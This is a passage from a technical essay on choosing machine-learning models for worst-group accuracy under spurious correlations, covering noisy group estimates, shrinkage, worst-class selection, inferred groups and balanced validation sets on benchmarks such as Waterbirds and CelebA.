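This approximation is meant for large numbers of groups and exaggerates the drop for the numbers used here. The texture dataset has about 120 images per group, and a fifth of them go to validation, which leaves at most about 24. If a model is truly 80% accurate on every group, σ is then about eight points. The expected minimum is about 72% with four groups, 66% with 16 and 61% with 64. (The formula would give 56% for 64 groups.)

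Scores on hard datasets can fall to zero, which causes trouble for Bayesian optimisation, the search method used in these experiments. The method fits a statistical model that predicts a configuration's score from its settings, then tries the configurations that look most promising or most uncertain. If nearly every configuration scores zero, the predicted scores barely differ and give the search little guidance.

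For example, suppose ten of the 64 groups are very hard and have 24 validation images each. One configuration is 5% accurate on all ten, and a better one is 10% accurate. The first configuration will misclassify every image in at least one hard group 97% of the time, and the second will do so 56% of the time, so both will often have a worst-group score of zero. The mean accuracy of the three worst groups is zero 60% of the time for the first but only 4% of the time for the second, so this criterion shows the improvement much more often.

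In *Stylized Meta-Album*, the same criterion guided the search and picked the final configuration, so the results don't separate the two effects. The three-group mean might help less with random search, because a flat score would still leave ties but couldn't misdirect the search.

### Shrinking noisy group accuracies

Another approach keeps the minimum but first corrects each group's accuracy for noise. Shrinkage moves a measured accuracy towards the mean of all the groups, and moves it further if the group is small. With $\hat a_g$ for the measured accuracy, $\bar a$ for the mean, $\sigma_g$ for the group's standard error and τ for the standard deviation of the true group accuracies, the corrected estimate is

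$$\tilde a_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,\hat a_g+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,\bar a$$

The corrected between-group variance from Lum and colleagues gives an estimate of τ². If the estimate is negative, they set it to zero, and every group then gets the mean.

Suppose the mean is 85% and τ is five points. A group of 13 examples with nine correct has a measured accuracy of 69%, and a group of 133 with 104 correct has 78%. With standard errors of 11 and 3.5 points, shrinkage changes the two accuracies to about 82% and 80%. The larger group is now the worst one, because there is stronger evidence that its accuracy is below the mean.

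In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) used this formula to estimate language models' accuracy on individual topics. They replaced the common mean with a prediction based on features such as the model's confidence and the topic's description. Over 1,000 repeated samples, the average squared error of their estimates was 30% lower than that of the measured accuracies and 20% lower than that of the predictions alone.

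Some forms of shrinkage are poorly suited to groups of different sizes. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) tested a common variant of the James–Stein estimator that shrinks all groups by the same proportion. With little data, it often did worse than giving every group the overall mean. Their own method shrinks small groups more.

Better estimates don't necessarily lead to better choices. If all the groups are the same size and every candidate has the same τ, a candidate's lowest shrunken accuracy is a weighted average of its mean and worst-group accuracy. This is the same kind of score as the earlier compromise between average and worst-group selection, except that the weight depends on the noise rather than on the researcher's beliefs about the test data.

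Estimating τ separately for each candidate helps balanced models, but not enough to decide between the balanced and lopsided models in the earlier example. Even if we knew each τ exactly, the two would look equally good, because shrinkage would bring all of the balanced model's scores to about 80% and raise the lopsided model's worst score from 78% to about 80%.

### Evidence from clinical trials

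Medical statisticians have tested the related question of whether shrinkage helps identify the patients for whom a drug works worst. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, simulated trials with many overlapping patient subgroups. In one simulation, the drug worked in 24 of 25 subgroups. The subgroup where it had no effect had the worst estimate in 51% of runs without shrinkage and 63% to 67% with it.

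In a second simulation, with 500 patients and 15 subgroups, the figure rose from 70% to between 77% and 90%. Models that included all the subgroups at once did best, but they also adjusted for patient characteristics that the simpler shrinkage models left out. With the same adjustment, the simpler models improved from 77–79% to 87–89%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the adjustment rather than the choice of shrinkage model.

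Shrinkage also made the failure look less serious. In the subgroup where the drug had no effect, the shrunken estimates showed, on average, a 9% to 21% reduction in the rate of events. But the unshrunken estimates were far too pessimistic about whichever subgroup happened to look worst, and shrinkage corrected most of that error.

The type of shrinkage matters. In an earlier version of the first simulation, *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) found that unshrunken estimates identified the right subgroup 51% of the time. The horseshoe, a method that shrinks most differences strongly but can leave a few large ones almost intact, raised this to 65%. Ridge regression, another standard shrinkage method, lowered it to 20%.

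These simulations suggest that moderate shrinkage can make it easier to find a failing group. However, their task is to find the worst group under one treatment. Model selection compares the worst groups of many models, so a method could find the worst group and still rank models badly.

### When smoothing hides a group that matters

Smoothing is easiest to justify when the validation groups are only a sample of the groups that matter. The worst Amazon validation reviewer doesn't appear in the test set, so a model gains little from doing well on that person. It needs to do well on difficult reviewers in general, and we can judge that better from a hundred poor scores than from one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 10th percentile may be a more reasonable target than the worst reviewer in real data, where some reviews may be spam or fake.

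Looking beyond the worst group is harder to justify when the same groups appear in the test set and each matters in its own right. With 16 groups, as in CivilComments, the interpolated 10th percentile lies between the second-worst and third-worst groups, so accuracy on the worst group could fall to zero without changing the score. The mean of the three worst groups would fall too, but three-point gains on the other two could offset a six-point loss on the worst. DCG gives the worst group somewhat more weight, so offsetting a one-point loss there takes a gain of about 1.6 points on the second-worst group or two points on the third-worst.

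Whether averaging helps also depends on whether the poor groups fail for the same reason. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background does badly on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so averaging the two accuracies measures that reliance with less noise. On CelebA, suppose the candidates differ only in their accuracy on blond men. Averaging in two much larger groups divides both the noise and the difference between candidates by three, so the choice is no more reliable.

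Shrinkage towards a common mean has a similar problem, because it assumes that before seeing the scores, we have no reason to expect any particular group to do worse than the others. Wolbers and colleagues discuss this assumption and suggest leaving an effect unshrunken when there is a strong prior reason to expect it. A spurious correlation is such a reason, because we can predict from it that the minority groups will probably do worst. These groups are also the smallest, so their scores would be shrunk the most.

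Predicting each group's accuracy from its class and attribute wouldn't necessarily help. In the earlier Waterbirds example, ERM was over 96% accurate when the bird matched its background and about 73% accurate when it didn't. Landbirds and waterbirds have nearly the same average accuracy, and so do land and water backgrounds. A model that adds an effect for the bird to an effect for the background would therefore predict 84% to 87% for all four groups and miss the low accuracy on mismatched ones. *SureMap* includes an extra term for each combination, which could preserve that difference if the data support it. But four groups are too few to estimate reliably how large such terms should be.

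With many small and interchangeable groups, the mean of several poor groups seems a better default than the minimum. Tuning by overall loss, which Zhang and colleagues advise when data is scarce, gives up almost all protection for a small group. A researcher with a few named groups could instead rank candidates by a smoothed score but reject any that fall below a minimum accuracy on any group. Checking the minimum takes few examples per group if it is meant only to catch severe failures. Requiring 14 correct answers out of 20 would have a 99% chance of rejecting a model that is 40% accurate on the group, and a 98% chance of accepting one that is 85% accurate.

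## Can models be chosen without group labels?

Every selection rule so far needs group labels in the validation set. Labelling is expensive when a group is rare, and impossible if nobody has noticed the attribute that misleads the model. Even methods that train without group labels usually depend on them for selection. Park and colleagues acknowledge that every method in their comparison used group labels for selection, including eight that otherwise use none.

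Settings still need to be chosen carefully. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained over 5,000 models with ERM and eight methods designed for spurious correlations. Within the usual ranges, the worst settings gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best settings. Tuning by average accuracy often fails, as it did for JTT and for Idrissi and colleagues.

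### Worst-class accuracy

Class labels require no extra labeling, because training already uses them. When each group is a combination of class and attribute, ignoring the attribute turns worst-group accuracy into worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class. Yang and colleagues tested this by training over 10,000 models across their 20 methods and 12 datasets. Selecting by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by less than two points on average.

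They also compared rules for when to stop training. The table shows how much worst-group test accuracy each rule loses compared with stopping at the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. The averages cover six datasets, three of which have their own columns: CelebA, CheXpert (chest X-rays that may show disease) and MetaShift (cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor backgrounds as the spurious attribute).

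| Stop at the best | Average loss | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 points | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 8.4 points | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Choosing models by worst-class accuracy works much better than choosing by overall accuracy on CheXpert, but hardly better on MetaShift. The likely reason is that much of the failure on CheXpert affects a whole class, so class labels are enough to detect it. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 41.7% there, and making the classes equally common in training raised it to 74.3%.

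They are less informative when a model fails on only part of a class. Let $w_{a\mid y}$ be the share of class *y*'s validation examples that have attribute *a*, and let $A_{y,a}$ be the model's accuracy on them. The accuracy on the class is

$$A_y=\sum_a w_{a\mid y}\,A_{y,a}$$

By the mixture bound, worst-class accuracy is never lower than worst-group accuracy, so a high worst-class accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy on the weak group. Worst-class accuracy can still rank models well if the weak group is in the weakest class and raising accuracy on the group also raises accuracy on the class.

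How much a gain on one group raises the class accuracy depends on the group's share of the class, $w_{a\mid y}$. On Waterbirds, half of the validation waterbirds are on land, so a one-point gain on that group raises the class accuracy by half a point. On CelebA, only 6% of the blond people are men, so a one-point gain on blond men raises the class accuracy by 0.06 points. The rule may do as well as it does on CelebA because blond people are only 15% of the training images, so settings that make a model more likely to predict "blond" would improve accuracy on both blond men and blond women.

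Choosing models by worst-class accuracy can fail completely. Suppose one model is 85% accurate on every group in the first class. In the second class, it is 97% accurate on 95% of the examples and 20% accurate on the rest, for a class accuracy of about 93%. Another model is 80% accurate on those remaining examples and has the same accuracy as the first model everywhere else. Both models have a worst-class accuracy of 85%, so the rule ranks them equally.

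The rule can also prefer the wrong model when the weak group is in the weakest class. Here are two hypothetical models evaluated on the CelebA validation set:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women (2,874 images) | 90% | 87% |
| Blond men (182 images) | 45% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 94% | 94% |
| Worst class | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Worst group | 45% | 80% |

Worst-class selection picks P, because a three-point gain on the women outweighs a 35-point loss on the men.

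Something similar seems to have happened to JTT. The next table compares worst-group test accuracy under the two selection rules. The figures come from Yang and colleagues, and Park and colleagues reprint the ones that used group labels. None of these methods uses group labels in training. (Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples.)

| Method | Waterbirds, by worst group | Waterbirds, by worst class | CelebA, by worst group | CelebA, by worst class |
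|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| Mixup | 78.2% | 77.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.2% | 75.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| JTT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 48.3% |

On Waterbirds, every method lost less than a point. On CelebA, two methods lost nothing, but JTT lost almost 22 points. JTT's score with group labels varied by about ten points between runs, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Still, an average loss of under two points doesn't rule out a much larger loss for a particular method and dataset.

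Worst-class accuracy is also of little use when groups are not tied to classes. On Amazon-WILDS, it would show which star rating the model predicts worst, but not which reviewers' ratings it predicts worst.

### Groups inferred from a biased model

Another option is to guess the groups. Most methods for this start with a reference model trained by ERM, which tends to rely on the spurious feature. Joshi and colleagues studied three of them:

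- JTT treats the examples that the reference model gets wrong as the minority.
- SPARE stops the reference model after a few epochs and clusters its outputs within each class.
- EIIL searches for the division into groups that makes the loss most sensitive to small changes in the reference model's outputs.

All three infer groups in the training set. A researcher could also infer groups in the validation set and score each candidate by its lowest accuracy on any inferred group.

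Errors are an imperfect guide to group membership, however. The ERM model from the first section was 72.6% accurate for waterbirds on land and 96.3% accurate for waterbirds on water. With those accuracies on the validation set, it would misclassify about 36 waterbirds on land and five on water. A minority group inferred from these errors would have 41 images, most of them correctly assigned, but it would miss 97 of the 133 waterbirds on land.

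Scores on this group would also be misleading. The reference model gets 0% on it by construction. A second model with the same accuracy on both true groups, but with independent errors, would get about 76%. Real models fall in between, but a candidate can still improve its score just by making different mistakes from the reference model.

Wrong labels also distort the inferred groups. If 5% of the CelebA validation images labelled as blond women actually showed women with dark hair, a good reference model would disagree with the labels on those 144 images. It might also misclassify 96 of the blond men. A candidate that identified everyone's hair colour correctly would then score only 40% on the inferred group. Wrong labels can harm training on inferred groups too. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists JTT's worst-group accuracy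 on Waterbirds as 84.6% with clean training labels and 6.0% after flipping 20% of them.

Inference also works less well if the network is slow to learn the spurious feature. Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoSun, a dataset for classifying places in which each type of place usually appears with one type of object. In the fast version, recreational places usually appear with golf balls. The slow version adds basketballs and tennis balls, so a network takes longer to learn the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

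| Method | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Balanced sampling with true group labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |

On the fast version, inferred groups were about as useful as true ones. On the slow version, the best inference method scored four points below balanced sampling with true labels. Joshi and colleagues explain that early in training, the network already relies partly on the place itself, so its outputs no longer separate the groups cleanly. They confirmed that the methods mistook more minority examples for majority ones.

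These experiments used inferred groups for training but true group labels for choosing the settings, so they don't show whether settings can be chosen without those labels. Inferring groups also adds settings to choose, such as how long to train the reference model or how many clusters to look for. Testing each choice normally requires inferring the groups again and training another final model. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking the inferred groups directly, by measuring how often they correctly separate majority from minority examples in the validation set, which still requires group labels for that set. This accuracy correlated strongly with final worst-group test accuracy, though less so for SPARE, and using it reduced the compute needed for selection about 100-fold.

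### Average accuracy on a balanced validation set

POTER, the reweighting method from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when it used average accuracy to choose models and no group labels, close to its usual 90.9%. It compares the training set with a reference set using optimal transport, which finds the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the least total movement. Movement between two images of the same class is measured as the squared distance between their features, and images of different classes can't be matched.

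The calculation gives each training image *i* a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. Images of a kind that is too common in the training set tend to have high values. POTER then trains one model by ERM, using the weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. (In practice, it also balances the classes and caps the largest weights.)

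The standard version builds its reference set from the two minority groups, while the version without group labels uses the whole validation set.

The whole validation set works as a reference on Waterbirds because it is balanced across backgrounds. It has 133 waterbirds on each background, while the training set has 56 on land and 1,057 on water. For the weighted training set to match it, a waterbird on land must count about 19 times as much as a waterbird on water. Likewise, a landbird on water must count about 19 times as much as a landbird on land. POTER can find roughly the right weights without background labels. The paper also says the balanced validation set probably helped.

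### How a validation set reveals the shift

Selection rules that use no group labels can benefit in the same way. Minority groups make up 5% of the Waterbirds training images but half of the validation images. In the earlier worked example, model A is better on the majority groups and model B is better on the minority groups. The table shows the score each model would get under each criterion, both on the actual validation set and on one with the training set's mix of groups.

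| Criterion | Actual validation set: A | Actual validation set: B | Training mix: A | Training mix: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 84.6% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 84.5% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 70% | 87% | 70% | 87% |

All three criteria pick B on the actual validation set, but only worst-group accuracy does with the training mix. A researcher who holds out random training examples for validation will have the training mix.

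This may help explain why tuning by average accuracy hurt JTT so much on Waterbirds. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues reported averages weighted by the training proportions. If they weighted the validation average in the same way, they lost the benefit of the balanced validation images.

Some benchmarks' validation sets are more informative than others. The shares below come from the group counts in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025), except for SpuCoSun's, which follow from Joshi and colleagues' description.

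| Benchmark | Rare group | Share of training set | Share of validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| SpuCoSun | Each minority group | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with negation | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Deep feature reweighting normally balances the validation groups before retraining the last layer. Without group labels, Yang and colleagues could balance only the classes, and they selected models by worst-class accuracy. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 90.4% to 73.7% on CelebA. The drop was probably smaller on Waterbirds because balancing the classes there also balances the backgrounds, while on CelebA it leaves men in only 6% of the blond images.

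Evidential Alignment, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, also benefits from balanced validation data. It first trains the last layer to output an amount of evidence $e_k\ge 0$ for each of *K* classes, and calculates an uncertainty for each example:

$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1)}$$

It then retrains the layer with the classes balanced, giving weight 1 to examples that the model classified correctly and weight *u* to the others. Because *u* can't exceed 1, this formula never gives a misclassified example more weight than a correctly classified one, although Ye and colleagues describe it as doing so. The weights therefore seem unlikely to be what makes the minority groups count more.

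The data are a more likely explanation. Evidential Alignment uses half of the validation set for both steps. On Waterbirds, that half contains about 300 minority images, more than the 240 in the entire training set. Worst-group accuracy was 92.2% with half the validation set and 83.0% with a tenth. On Waterbirds, the method came within a point of deep feature reweighting with group labels (92.9%), but on CelebA it was about four points behind (84.4% against 88.3%).

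Ye and colleagues used the other half of the validation set for selection. They tested average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy as criteria and settled on worst-class accuracy for a fair comparison without group labels. They don't report how the results differed. Waterbirds alone might not have shown much difference, since all three criteria can select the same model on its validation set.

A researcher can check for this kind of help by holding back some random training examples and comparing an ERM model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the validation set. For the ERM model from the first section, these would be about 97% and 86%. A gap like that shows that the validation data contain cases the model handles badly, even if nobody knows what those cases have in common. If there is no gap, average validation accuracy will probably favour the same models as average training performance.

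### What replaces the labels

Each substitute relies on an assumption about the data:

- Worst-class selection assumes that the weak group is in the class with the lowest accuracy, and that it is either a large part of the class or improves along with the rest of it.
- Inferred groups depend on the reference model making its mistakes because of the spurious feature, not because of wrong labels or difficult images.
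- Average accuracy works only if the groups that matter are common enough in the validation set to affect the average.

A few labels can test the first assumption, especially if the researcher labels only the model's mistakes. Model P misclassifies about 287 blond women and 100 blond men, so men are 26% of its errors on blond people but only 6% of the blond people. A random sample of 40 of these errors would include about ten men, compared with two or three if gender made no difference. A sample of 40 from model Q's errors would include about four. Forty labels are far fewer than the roughly 3,000 needed to find every blond man in the validation set, but someone still has to suspect that gender matters.
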